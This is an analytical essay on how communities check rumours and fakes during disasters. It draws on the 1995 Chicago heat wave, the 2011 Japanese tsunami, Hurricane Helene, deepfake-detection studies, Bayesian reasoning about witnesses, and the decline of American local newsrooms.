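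The Maui fires also show a limit of Shibutani's explanation of rumour. The people he describes share a predicament and generally want the right answer, because they will have to live with the consequences of a wrong one. But FEMA saw accounts linked to China spreading a story that a "weather weapon" had started the fires, and people running accounts from another country don't have the same reason to drop a story when it turns out to be false.

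Mass panic is rare. Lindell and Perry write that when people respond badly to a disaster, the cause is more often poor information than poor reasoning. In their review of research on warnings, Mileti and Peek (2000) also try to dispel popular myths about how the public reacts. The bank scare fits this view because joining the queue can be sensible, even though it looks like panic.

The belief that people panic in disasters can itself do harm. As Hurricane Carla approached in 1961, the Texas state government decided against a general evacuation warning, partly because it feared panic, and left the decision to local governments. Reassuring people can do more harm than not warning them. In 1985, after the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, national television told viewers there was no cause for alarm. A mudflow destroyed the town of Armero several hours later, and the disaster killed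 about 24,000 people.

### Who turns up to help

People also organise into groups to respond to a disaster. The Disaster Research Center, which began at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware, classified these groups by whether they were doing their usual work and whether they had kept their usual structure.

| Group | Work | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
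| Established | Usual | Usual | Emergency operators answering calls |
| Expanding | Usual | New | A Red Cross branch that takes on hundreds of volunteers to run shelters |
| Extending | New | Usual | A county bus service that uses its vans to evacuate people |
| Emergent | New | New | Neighbours who form a team to search damaged houses |

A newsroom covering a flood is an established group, at least while it can still publish. A library that opens as a place to charge phones and ask about missing relatives is an extending group. It already has staff and a building people can find, but it may never have done this work. Organisations generally cope better in an emergency when the work resembles what they do every day, so library staff who answer questions all year have less to learn than the staff of a swimming pool.

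Emergent groups can start within hours and reach places that nobody else has reached. Occupy Sandy, the relief network that activists set up after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, is a well-known example. But a new group has no record by which residents can judge it. That matters little when residents can see its members clearing a fallen tree, but it matters more when the group asks for donations online or tells people which roads are safe, because an impostor could also claim to be a new group of volunteers.

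### Two neighbourhoods in Chicago

The best-known evidence on whether social ties and meeting places save lives is Klinenberg's comparison of North Lawndale and Little Village, adjoining Chicago neighbourhoods whose death rates differed sharply in the 1995 heat wave.

The temperature in Chicago reached 106°F (41°C) on 13 July 1995. Over the following week, 739 more people died in the city than normal, many of them alone behind locked doors, according to Klinenberg's *Heat Wave*. Klinenberg compared two neighbourhoods, North Lawndale and Little Village, which had similar numbers of older residents and similar shares of them living alone or in poverty. Nineteen people died in North Lawndale, or 40 per 100,000 residents, against three in Little Village, or 4 per 100,000 (Healy, 2005, *Hot in the City*).

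Klinenberg's explanation to PBS begins decades earlier, when the big employers left North Lawndale. The banks and grocery shops followed, and then families, until a neighbourhood that once held over 100,000 people had fewer than 50,000. Older people who stayed had fewer reasons to go out and fewer neighbours to notice if they didn't. Little Village had crowded pavements and busy shops, so older residents had somewhere to go and people were more likely to notice if they were absent.

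The neighbourhoods also differed in ethnicity, with North Lawndale 96% Black and Little Village 85% Latino. Across Chicago, Latinos made up about 25% of the population but only 2% of the heat deaths, so Little Village's low rate may partly reflect family arrangements, health or age that Latinos shared across the city. Many Chicagoans attributed the low Latino death rate to "family values". Klinenberg replies that Latinos tended to live in dense, lively neighbourhoods, and that such places make close family ties possible. He may be right, but if ethnicity and street life went together across the city, comparing two neighbourhoods can't separate their effects.

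The numbers are also small. If three more people had died in Little Village, North Lawndale's death rate would have been about five times as high as Little Village's instead of ten, although chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. We can't tell from a neighbourhood's death rate whether the nineteen people who died in North Lawndale were the ones who had stopped going out, because that requires knowing how each of them had lived.

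A later heat wave offers some evidence that contact matters. In 1999 the city telephoned older residents, sent police officers and other workers to knock on the doors of those who lived alone, and ran free buses to cooling centres. This time 110 people died. Klinenberg credits the response with the lower toll, though the two heat waves differed and the city took several measures at once. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reports more generally that members of socially isolated groups are more likely to respond to warnings late or not at all.

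### The tsunami in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck off north-eastern Japan at 2.46 p.m., and the first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later. More than 18,400 people died, most of them in the tsunami. The share of residents who died ranged from none to a tenth across towns on the same coast, which let researchers compare far more places than Klinenberg could.

Aldrich and Sawada (2015), in *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, found that the height of the wave, social capital and local support for Japan's long-ruling party all helped to explain the death rate across 133 municipalities. Voting for a party does not itself help people evacuate, so party support is presumably a proxy for something else, perhaps public works. The measure of social capital could also be a proxy for something else.

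Because a municipality can contain dozens of neighbourhoods, *Substitute or Complement?* (Ye and Aldrich, 2019) studied all 561 neighbourhoods that the tsunami flooded, which averaged about 1,364 residents each. Interviews and news reports provided a plausible explanation of how social ties saved people. Younger and fitter residents could reach high ground on their own, but many older people could not, and survived because neighbours, relatives or volunteer firefighters came into their homes and took them out on their backs, on mopeds or by car.

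Ye and Aldrich could not count friendships, so they estimated social ties with an index based on the number of cultural centres, non-profit organisations, and public facilities such as libraries and gyms per resident. They controlled for the height of the wave and the seawall, the age of the population and several other differences. A higher score was associated with fewer deaths only among people over 65, mainly in poorer and less educated neighbourhoods, with no visible difference in wealthier ones. This fits the idea that ties matter most to people who have little else to rely on.

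Aldrich (2023), in *How social infrastructure saves lives*, reanalysed the same data and found more mixed results. He separated the meeting places from the non-profits, which the earlier index had combined. Neighbourhoods with more libraries, community halls and parks for their size lost fewer older residents. When he matched neighbourhoods that were otherwise alike, those with an above-average number of these facilities had a death rate among the over-65s about 1.1 percentage points lower, against an average of 4.7%. But the evidence for that gap is weak, with a reported p-value of 0.1, meaning that a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if the facilities had no effect. Neighbourhoods with more non-profits had more deaths, and the statistical evidence for that was much stronger.

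Aldrich also argues that meeting places save more lives for the money than seawalls. He estimates that an extra metre of seawall might save 40 older people at a cost of $5 million, while one more library, park or hall might save 26 for $1 million. The second figure is hard to accept for a single building. By his own estimate, one more site for every 1,000 residents lowers the death rate among older people by 0.15 percentage points. In a neighbourhood of 1,364 people, that comes to two lives at most, even if every resident were over 65. Saving 26 would require a much larger population, and presumably many more buildings.

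Social ties may also have contributed to deaths. *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* has an unusually good design because researchers had surveyed older people in one coastal area seven months before the tsunami. Of the 860 participants, 33 died in the tsunami. Better-connected participants were more likely to die that day, although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the next three years, however, participants who often saw other people died at less than half the rate of the rest.

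*Impact of socioeconomic status and demographic composition on disaster mortality*, another comparison of communities, found higher death rates where more households contained three generations. One likely reason is that people went back for their parents or children. The saying *tsunami tendenko*, used on that coast, means that people should run for high ground separately and trust their relatives to do the same. Aldrich (2011), in *Institutional and Local Responses to the 2011 Tohoku Disaster*, listed caregiving among the possible reasons for the uneven death toll, along with the shape of the bay, the distance to shelter and memories of smaller waves, which had led people to think they were safe.

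Social ties probably saved older people who could not have left alone, and put some of their rescuers in danger. The evidence for libraries and halls in particular is much weaker than the title of Aldrich's paper suggests.

### Hurricane Helene

In Chicago and Japan the threat was physical, and the main thing neighbours could offer was help. Hurricane Helene, which hit western North Carolina on 27 September 2024, brought both a physical disaster and an information disruption. It dropped up to 30 inches (76 centimetres) of rain on mountains that tropical storms usually miss, and the floods and mudslides cut off whole communities.

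Rutherford County's emergency manager rang Kerry Giles, who ran the county's public transport, in the middle of the night to ask whether she could authorise vans to evacuate trapped residents. Later that morning, the manager asked her to answer the phones at the emergency operations centre, deal with reporters, and tell residents about rescues, supplies and safety. Giles replied, "If you can get me out, I will come," because a tree had fallen on her house and others blocked the way out (Long, 2026, *After the Flood Came the Lies*).

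Giles said that within hours the county's 911 operators had received more than 500 requests to find missing people. The storm had knocked out mobile phone towers and electricity, so many of the missing were probably safe but unable to tell anyone. Milling normally spreads the work of checking across thousands of private calls. With the phones down, much of that work fell to one small office, where the person in charge of public information had been running buses the day before.

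False stories soon followed. According to one, FEMA would give survivors no more than $750, but that was only an initial payment for food and other urgent needs. According to others, the agency was confiscating donations, or the government planned to seize the ruined village of Chimney Rock, in Rutherford County, for the lithium nearby. The county publicly denied that any meeting about such a plan had taken place. Chuck Edwards, the region's Republican congressman, published his own list of rebuttals. People who distrusted a Democratic administration may have trusted his list more than FEMA's.

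People also shared an AI-made picture of a crying girl in a boat, clutching a puppy. A Republican National Committee member who had posted it left it up after learning it was fake, because she felt it stood for what people were going through. The picture contained no advice, and it probably did less damage than the story about the $750. That story, like the others about aid, didn't depend on AI, but it gave people a reason not to apply for money they needed.

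Some of the harm came from officials' reactions to reports they could not check quickly. In mid-October, FEMA stopped sending staff door to door in parts of the area after hearing that armed militia were hunting them, so for a few days people there had to go to FEMA's fixed sites for help. Sheriff's deputies arrested one man with guns and concluded that he had acted alone and that there had been no truckload of militia, so the threat was real but the report had exaggerated it.

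Radio filled part of the gap. Blue Ridge Public Radio, based in Asheville, stayed on air and carried briefings by officials in neighbouring Buncombe County. People could listen in their cars without mains power or a phone signal. The broadcasts gave everyone in range the same news at the same time, though listeners could not learn from them whether their own relatives were alive.

Two years later, officials in the region told Long that they were better prepared to deal with conspiracy theories. Their experience gives this claim some weight but does not prove it. Conditions have also worsened in some respects. Bittle reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, that the big social media companies have largely stopped fact-checking, and that federal job cuts have left government agencies understaffed.

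### From floods to fakes

Mileti and Peek conclude that people respond to warnings according to the same principles whatever the hazard. If so, much of this research should apply to a bank hoax or a forged evacuation order. People would look for confirmation, turn to those they know, watch what their neighbours do, and mostly behave sensibly given what they have heard.

People warned of a flood, though, eventually see whether it comes. Lindell and Perry point out that hazards differ in how much people can perceive for themselves. People can see and hear a tornado, but they can't sense radiation. Most fakes are closer to radiation, because people can't check them with their own senses. Residents can't see whether a bank is solvent, for example, so those who distrust every report about it can only look at what other people are doing. Unlike a river, a forger can also adapt to the way people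 check.

In the tsunami, neighbours mostly gave each other physical help. A man can carry his neighbour up a hill without understanding earthquakes, but to help her judge a suspicious recording, he has to know something she doesn't or know whom to ask. If he has heard the same recording from the same source, he may only make her more confident in it. The Chicago and Japan studies measured deaths, not beliefs, so they are evidence that local ties and places get help to people, but not that such ties make people better informed.

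Chicago's institutions also handled a dispute over the facts badly. When the county's medical examiner reported hundreds of heat deaths, Mayor Richard M. Daley suggested that many of those people would have died anyway, and many local journalists shared his doubts. Medical examiners around the country endorsed the count, yet Klinenberg said in 2002 that Chicagoans were still likely to say that not all the deaths had been "really real". A trusted local figure had cast doubt on true information, without anyone forging anything.

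The advice about time is the hardest to transfer. In a tsunami, milling (checking with others before acting) kills people, so they should run first and ask afterwards. In a bank hoax, milling protects people, because someone who spends half an hour on the phone may find out that the story is false before acting on it. A resident who gets an alarming message does not know which situation she is in, but she can compare the consequences of being wrong. Climbing a hill for nothing wastes an afternoon, while staying on the beach could kill her, so she should go without checking. Joining a run on a sound bank does harm, and a short delay usually does her little, especially if a guarantee covers her deposit, so she should check first. A forger who understands this will prefer to fake emergencies in which people are right not to wait.

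## Why checking with a nearby source works, and when it fails

Studying an alarming picture for signs of forgery helps a resident very little, because most people are bad at telling deepfakes from real media. It can help a great deal to ask someone in a position to know, but only if that person has information that didn't come from the picture.

### Judging by eye and ear

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers that had tested 86,155 people on high-quality fakes. People were right 55.5% of the time on average, with a margin of error wide enough to include pure guessing. They did best with audio, at 62%, and worst with text, at 52%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of faces and found an accuracy of 56.1%, which is better than chance but not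 by enough to rely on.

In recent tests, people trying to spot AI-generated media scored a little above 60% on average, and much lower against the best generators. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults on everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants judged 62.5% correctly. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Its twenty reviewers spotted 60.3% of the fakes overall, but only 40.7% of those made with Seedance 2.0.

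*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) comes closest to testing the case of a damaged bridge. It asked 136 participants to tell real photographs of dented cars, storm damage and broken goods from fakes. They were right 64.8% of the time, but did no better than guessing on fakes from the two strongest generators. Looking for longer didn't help. The quickest fifth of answers, at about 12 seconds, were 72% correct, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes, were 61% correct, probably because people spend longer on pictures they find hard to judge.

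Newer fakes are sometimes easier to spot. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that untrained people judged 75% to 82% of single images correctly when the fake faces came from GPT-5, compared with 56% to 58% for a generator published in 2020. The newer faces tended to look too perfect. A short course on the flaws of GPT-5 images raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, and performance across the study had not significantly declined five months later. But a general course covering several generators made almost no difference with GPT-5 images, and a resident cannot know which generator a forger used. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), people judged the same videos twice and learned the right answer after each one, yet their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on another. Skill with pictures may not help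 with recordings either, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that it does not carry over from faces to voices.

People also reject real material. Tan and colleagues' participants mistook 35.8% of the genuine photographs for fakes, including about half of the receipts. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found that viewers recognised real footage of natural scenery only 48% of the time. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared a listening game with a similar one from 2021. Players caught just over 70% of fake voices both times, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The players chose to take part and the two games used different recordings, so some of the fall may come from the material. If the trend is real, people have become more suspicious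 without getting better at catching fakes.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they should pass information on. Xue and colleagues found that people who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share the videos with family and friends. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident. These are correlations, so they don't show that overconfidence causes sharing.

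Detection software does not yet solve the problem. Liang and colleagues tested several detectors built on AI models that can interpret video. On average, these flagged 46% of the fakes in their original form. They flagged only 1.4% after the researchers simulated what happens to a video as people share it, by compressing and shrinking the clips, lowering the frame rate and adding a news-style badge.

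So people increasingly have to judge where a picture came from, and look for a second source, instead of relying on how it looks.

### What a witness is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's belief. In its odds form, it is:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{probability of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{probability of the evidence if the claim is false}}$$

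The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely to turn up whether a claim is true or false has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly someone believes the claim.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance a town's bridge has collapsed on a given night is 1 in 10,000. A picture of the wreckage will appear online with probability 0.9 if the bridge has collapsed, and a fake one will appear with probability 0.001 if it hasn't. The picture therefore has a likelihood ratio of 900, and someone who sees it should put the chance of a collapse at about 8%. If AI makes such fakes ten times as common, the 0.001 becomes 0.01, the ratio drops to 90, and the viewer should put the chance of a collapse at only 0.9%. A real photograph of a collapse becomes weaker evidence by the same factor, which adds to the liar's dividend.

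A resident who has seen the picture rings a friend who lives beside the bridge. The friend looks out of the window and is right 99% of the time, whether or not the bridge is standing. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

| What the resident learns, when fakes are cheap | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.01% |
| A picture of the wreckage is online | 90 | 0.9% |
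| The friend also reports damage | 99 | 47% |
| The friend repeats her report | 1 | 47% |
| A second, independent witness reports damage | 99 | 99% |

If the friend reports no damage instead, the chance falls from 0.9% to about 1 in 11,000. That is roughly where it stood before the picture appeared, and low enough to settle the matter for practical purposes.

Even when such a good witness reports damage, the chance that the bridge has collapsed is only about even, because collapses are so rare. Over a million such nights, the bridge would collapse on 100, and on about 89 of those there would be both a picture and a friend reporting damage. On about 10,000 other nights there would be a false picture and a sound bridge, and the friend would mistakenly report damage on 100 of them. A report of damage is therefore slightly more likely to come from a mistake than from a collapse. This is why it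 takes a second witness to establish a collapse, though one is enough to rule it out.

Inspecting the picture provides far less evidence than ringing the friend. Tan and colleagues' participants accepted 64.2% of real photographs and 34.6% of fakes, so a verdict of "looks real" from one of them would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, or about 1.2 for fakes from the strongest generator. Inspection also can't expose a genuine photograph of a different bridge. The main reason to check with someone nearby is that the friend's report keeps its likelihood ratio of 99 however easy fakes become to make, as long as the forger can't imitate or mislead her.

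Even at 0.9%, a railway would have to stop its trains, as happened in Lancaster, and it would need the witness in order to restart them.

### When two sources are really one

The second witness adds as much evidence as the first only if the two are independent, meaning that once we know whether the bridge is standing, knowing what one witness says doesn't help us predict what the other will say. Someone who merely repeats the friend's report would say the same thing whether or not the friend was right, so their report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

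Even a small chance of copying makes the second witness's report much weaker evidence. If there is one chance in ten that he is only passing on what the friend said, the likelihood ratio of his report falls from 99 to about 9, and the resident should be 89% sure of the collapse instead of 99%. If the chance of copying is one in two, the ratio is about 2 and she should be 64% sure. She can recover most of the report's lost value by asking whether he saw the bridge himself.

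The same applies to institutions. If the newspaper, the library and the council all get their news of the bridge from one post, residents who check with all three are still relying on that post.

### A town with one trusted hub

People often don't ask where a report came from. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when a large group of such people will still reach the truth. They cite laboratory experiments in which people in networks of only three did fairly well in some circumstances, but had trouble judging repeated observations and second-hand information of uncertain origin.

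In their model, which builds on one by the statistician Morris DeGroot, everyone starts with an estimate of some true value, such as the share of deposits that a shaky bank can repay. Each estimate is off by a random error. The errors are independent and average out to zero. In every round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, possibly including their own:

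$$p_i(t) = \sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(t-1)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is person $i$'s estimate after round $t$, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of attention that $i$ gives to $j$. Each person's shares add up to 1 and never change. People don't adjust for hearing the same information twice by different routes.

If a chain of attention leads from everyone to everyone else, and the estimates don't cycle forever, they all converge to a weighted average of the starting estimates, $\sum_i s_i\, p_i(0)$, where $s_i$ is person $i$'s influence. People gain influence when influential people listen to them, so $s_j = \sum_i s_i T_{ij}$. In the simplest case, where attention is always mutual and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence is their number of contacts divided by the total of everyone's contacts.

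Golub and Jackson prove that the shared estimate approaches the truth as the network grows if, and only if, the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. In a large crowd where nobody has much influence, the errors cancel. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, the same share of that person's error stays in the final answer, however many others join. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) notes that more equal networks also combine information better in other models of learning.

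One of their examples resembles a town with a single trusted newspaper. Every resident listens only to the newspaper and to themselves. If each resident gives the newspaper a share $a$ of their attention, and it gives them a combined share $b$ of its own, the newspaper's influence is $a/(a+b)$, whatever the size of the town. If residents give the newspaper half their attention and it gives them a tenth of its own, it has 83% of the influence. If each side gives the other only a twentieth, the newspaper still has half.

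In such a town, almost everything depends on whether the hub is right. This can work well when the hub is an opinion leader whose information is much better than everyone else's, an exception Golub and Jackson make, such as a reporter who has just spoken to the bank's regulator. But the residents in the model would give her just as much weight if she had only read the same WhatsApp message as everyone else.

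A newspaper that listens to its readers is safer. If it gave them half its attention instead of a tenth, its influence would fall from 83% to 50%. Having several hubs also helps. If five outlets shared the residents' attention equally, each would have about 17% of the influence. A fixed handful of outlets still fails the strict condition, but their errors would partly cancel if each did its own reporting. If all five reprinted the same report, they would in effect be a single hub.

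The assumption that errors are independent matters even more when the problem is a fake. If everyone in town has seen the same forged video, they all start with the same error, and averaging their views won't remove it, even if they all have equal influence. Someone has to bring in new evidence to correct it.

Most people also start with no information about a sudden event. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to this case and finds that the final view may reflect only a fraction of what people originally knew, even in networks that would otherwise have reached the truth. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) uses a related model in which people form their views one after another, and finds that the early ones have too much influence on the rest. If real towns behave similarly, a correction needs to be both accurate and early to work.

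### The race between spread and checking

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten people in a town of 10,000 see a fake at noon, and that the number who have seen it doubles every ten minutes. After $t$ minutes, the fake has reached $10 \times 2^{t/10}$ people, which is 80 at 12:30, 640 at 1:00, 5,120 at 1:30 and the whole town by 1:40.

Every ten minutes that a checker saves halves the number of people who see the fake before the correction comes out. But the correction also has to spread. If the checker finishes at one o'clock and tells ten people, and the correction spreads as fast as the fake, only 160 people will have seen it by the time the fake has reached the whole town. A newspaper that sends the correction to 2,000 subscribers at one o'clock starts well ahead of the fake, which would need about 76 minutes to grow from ten people to that many.

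The concentration of attention that makes a hub dangerous in Golub and Jackson's model also lets it catch up with a rumour. They show that how quickly people come to agree has no necessary connection with whether they agree on the truth. If everyone in a town listens to only one source, they agree at once, whether or not that source is right. It therefore seems sensible for a hub to use its reach only after someone has spoken to a witness, and for a second organisation to be able to contradict it.

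Residents can slow the fake by ringing someone before they forward it. If enough of them do this that its reach doubles every twenty minutes instead of every ten, it will have reached 80 people by one o'clock rather than 640. Milling, in which people check with each other before acting, slows it somewhat without anyone planning it.

Real rumours spread less regularly than this. They slow down once most recipients have already seen them, and they can jump when somebody with a large audience shares them. One post from a local Instagram account with 5,000 followers can spread a rumour as far as nine doublings would. The Pikesville recording spread this way on a larger scale.

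### Out of sight, imitated or closed

A nearby source has an advantage only if it is near the event. The friend by the bridge knows no more than anyone else about a flood in Nepal or a remark by a presidential candidate. A librarian or reporter can still help by finding someone who is there, or a fact-checker who has already asked, but this takes longer and the resident has to trust more people.

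Cloned voices make it harder to trust a phone call. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical listener judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. The review *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports that listeners correctly identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Forensic examiners normally compare recordings to establish who is speaking, but *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) points out that a clone may also match the real speaker strongly on that test.

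Knowing the person may not be enough either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a university professor they knew and correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that people do better with the voice of a partner or close friend, but it tested only unfamiliar voices. Head teachers, councillors and bank managers are probably easier to impersonate than a partner or close friend, since many people know their voices slightly and few know them well. A resident who gets a strange call that seems to come from one of them can check it by hanging up and ringing a number she already has, since a forger who can copy a voice usually can't answer that person's phone.

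Checking also fails when no one is available to do it. At the doubling rate above, a fake posted at 11 p.m. would reach the whole town before 1 a.m., and a library that opens at 9 a.m. could only help with the aftermath. Faster checking during the day would not solve this. Someone has to be on call at night, or residents need the number of a person who is willing to be woken.

When a town's newspaper closes, residents can no longer learn anything from what it doesn't report. Suppose the paper would report a real bridge collapse within an hour nine times out of ten, and would never report a false one. If an hour passes without a report, a reader who had put the chance of a collapse at 0.9% should lower it to about 0.09%, without having to call anyone. Once the paper has closed, it publishes nothing whether or not the bridge has collapsed, so the reader's estimate should stay at 0.9%.

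## What local newsrooms contribute and what their closure costs

If a rumour says a local bridge has collapsed, the newspaper's silence is evidence against it only if someone at the paper would have noticed a real collapse. Many American papers still publish but have nobody to send out at night, so readers are wrong to take their silence as reassurance. A newsroom can lose most of its ability to check false reports years before the paper closes.

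### What a newsroom does about a fake

The simplest thing a reporter can do is go and look, as a BBC reporter did at the bridge in Lancaster. Anyone nearby could do the same, but a reporter does it as a job, and readers who know her name have some reason to believe that her photograph is not another fake.

Reporters also know whom to ring. Someone who has covered a town's schools for three years will have mobile numbers for the superintendent, the union and several head teachers. Those numbers are more useful now that forgers can clone voices, because the reporter saved them long before any forger took an interest in the town.

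A newsroom's archive of old editions and photographs helps expose the most common kind of hoax, an old picture with a new caption. An editor can check whether a photograph of a flooded high street was taken in a flood ten years ago. The archive would not have identified the Australian car accident behind the Bradford stabbing hoax, but a crime reporter could have called the police and learned that there had been no stabbing.

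A newspaper can then publish its findings under its own name, where people can look them up later, whereas a librarian who corrects a rumour at the desk corrects it for one person. Published reporting also gives chatbots accurate information to draw on. Waldman argues that without enough local reporters, AI will be less accurate and more likely to spread misinformation.

Editors also have a legal reason to check what they publish. In Britain and the United States, people can sue a newspaper that prints a damaging falsehood about them, whereas American law mostly protects social media companies from liability for what their users post. If The Banner had carelessly presented the Pikesville recording as genuine, the principal could have sued it, while a claim against the platforms that carried the clip would have been much weaker. Libel law only encourages care with falsehoods that harm somebody's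 reputation, so it gives editors no reason to check a false report about a bridge. The risk of being sued can also lead a two-person weekly without a lawyer to hold back a true story.

### How many reporters are left

Researchers at Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, count American local news outlets every year. In October 2026 they reported that 238 counties, about one in thirteen, were news deserts, meaning they had no locally based source of news. That was 26 more than a year earlier, the largest increase in at least five years of records, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004, and fewer than 900 of them come out three or more times a week.

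Medill counted 170 newspaper closures between July 2025 and August 2026. In *Local TV's chokehold makes newspapers look competitive*, Fischer (2026) compares this with 148 in the previous year's report and calculates that the pace of losses has risen by about 15%, but the new count covers more than a year. If the earlier one covered twelve months, papers closed at about the same rate in both periods, roughly twelve or thirteen a month. The rise in news deserts is more worrying because it means closures are reaching counties with no other newsroom.

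The big chains drove earlier waves of consolidation, but Fischer reports that the ten largest newspaper companies were responsible for less than a tenth of recent closures. Midsize private chains accounted for more than 40% and small independent owners for about a third. These owners already had thin margins when the price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year. Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) gives a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites. Waldman expects AI to reduce revenue further, since people who get their answer from a summary don't need to click through to the story.

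Southern Illinois shows how newsroom closures make it harder for reporters to check events in person. Closures in 2026 left a 130-mile stretch of five counties with essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional paper, the *Southern Illinoisan* in Marion, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told Medill that in outlying counties "no one's getting there routinely." If a picture of a burst levee at Cairo, in the far south of the state, circulated at night, the paper might need hours to get someone there and would have to rely on phone calls with officials until then.

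Medill found 75 local news start-ups in the latest year, and the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) puts the total since 2022 at 287. Fischer notes that most of them serve cities, not the rural places that closures have hit hardest. One exception is a service in southern Illinois that a press foundation and a university started in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant. Its reporters include students and freelancers. Some cities still have plenty of news. In *A healthy degree of vitality*, Culpepper (2026) points to Minneapolis and St Paul, where over three million people have a large daily, a strong public radio station and several other newsrooms.

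A count of outlets doesn't show how few people work in them. The annual *Local Journalist Index* estimates the number of journalists, adjusting for those who work part-time or for several outlets. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) gives the national average as 7.8 journalists per 100,000 residents, down from about 40 in 2002. For a town of 10,000, that means less than one journalist instead of four. The previous year's figure was 8.2, but the researchers have since changed their method, so the small drop may not be real. Rebuild Local News is Waldman's campaign group, and its partner in the study, Muck Rack, sells a database of journalists. Both benefit from attention to the problem, but Medill's independent counts also show a decline.

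In 77% of counties, the study also found no article about education in the first three months of 2026 that mentioned a local community by name. This probably overstates the gap, since software had to recognise the place, and it could confirm a local setting for only about 182,000 of 4.2 million articles. Even so, Pikesville was lucky that the reporter who rang the principal's union covered education full-time for The Banner, which now has 100 journalists. Many counties have no reporter covering schools, or no newsroom at all, to check a fake recording of a principal.

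### Television

Local television still reaches many people who don't read a newspaper, but fewer companies now decide what it covers. Medill counted commercial television newsrooms for the first time in 2026 and found 678. The ten largest owners control 75% of them, whereas the ten largest newspaper owners control less than a quarter of papers. Mergers eliminated at least ten television newsrooms in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

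In March 2026, Circle City Broadcasting, which already owned one Indianapolis station, took over a second, WRTV, and most of WRTV's staff of about 60 immediately lost their jobs. Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna could also affect the city, where Nexstar owns two other stations and Tegna owns a third. The purchase is complete, but lawsuits have stopped the companies from combining their operations, and Nexstar has agreed to sell Tegna's Indianapolis station. Fischer reports that 33 of Tegna's 48 newsrooms nationwide are in places where Nexstar already operates.

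When newsrooms merge, someone checking a rumour mainly loses independent sources, since two channels that share a newsroom are effectively one source. University of Delaware researchers found duplicated content in 39% of American television markets as early as 2019. Fewer newsrooms could still mean better ones. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) quotes the news director of one of Nexstar's Indianapolis stations, who argued that merging had let it cover more than any competitor. Viewers, however, told the city's public editor that the news was repetitive.

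Waldman writes that television broadcasters have also tended to rely on newspaper reporters for much of their original reporting, so a newspaper's closure can leave the local station with less to broadcast even if the station keeps all its staff.

### What people use instead

Medill commissioned a survey of people who live in news deserts. Among those who follow the news daily, 51% said they got local news from sources other than journalists, according to beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*. The most common sources were social media groups, such as those on Facebook and Nextdoor (42%), and local television (41%), followed by search engines (35%), friends and family (33%) and influencers (30%). MediaPost's *Starved For News* adds local radio and podcasts (25%) and reports that many respondents did not feel they were missing anything.

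In ordinary weeks, Facebook groups may be an adequate substitute for a local paper. A group can announce a burst water main faster than a weekly paper, and its members can go and look at a bridge. But Facebook groups also carried appeals in Britain to find a girl who was not missing, and an unpaid moderator may have nobody to call to check such posts. Local television in a news desert usually comes from a city in another county, so its reporters may be hours away.

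People who rely on these sources seem to trust local news less. Media Confidential's *News Deserts Turning To Alternatives For Local News* (2026) reports that 46% of people in news deserts trust it, compared with 59% elsewhere. Losing the local paper may have lowered their trust, but people in these counties may already have trusted the news less before the paper closed.

### What changes after a newspaper closes

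Counties with few journalists tend to have less civic participation. Rebuild Local News reports that the fifth of counties with the fewest journalists average 40 on an index of voting, volunteering and similar activities, compared with 58 for the fifth with the most. But poverty and population loss could cause both the shortage of journalists and the low participation. To measure the effect of a closure, researchers need to compare places that lost a newsroom with similar places that kept theirs.

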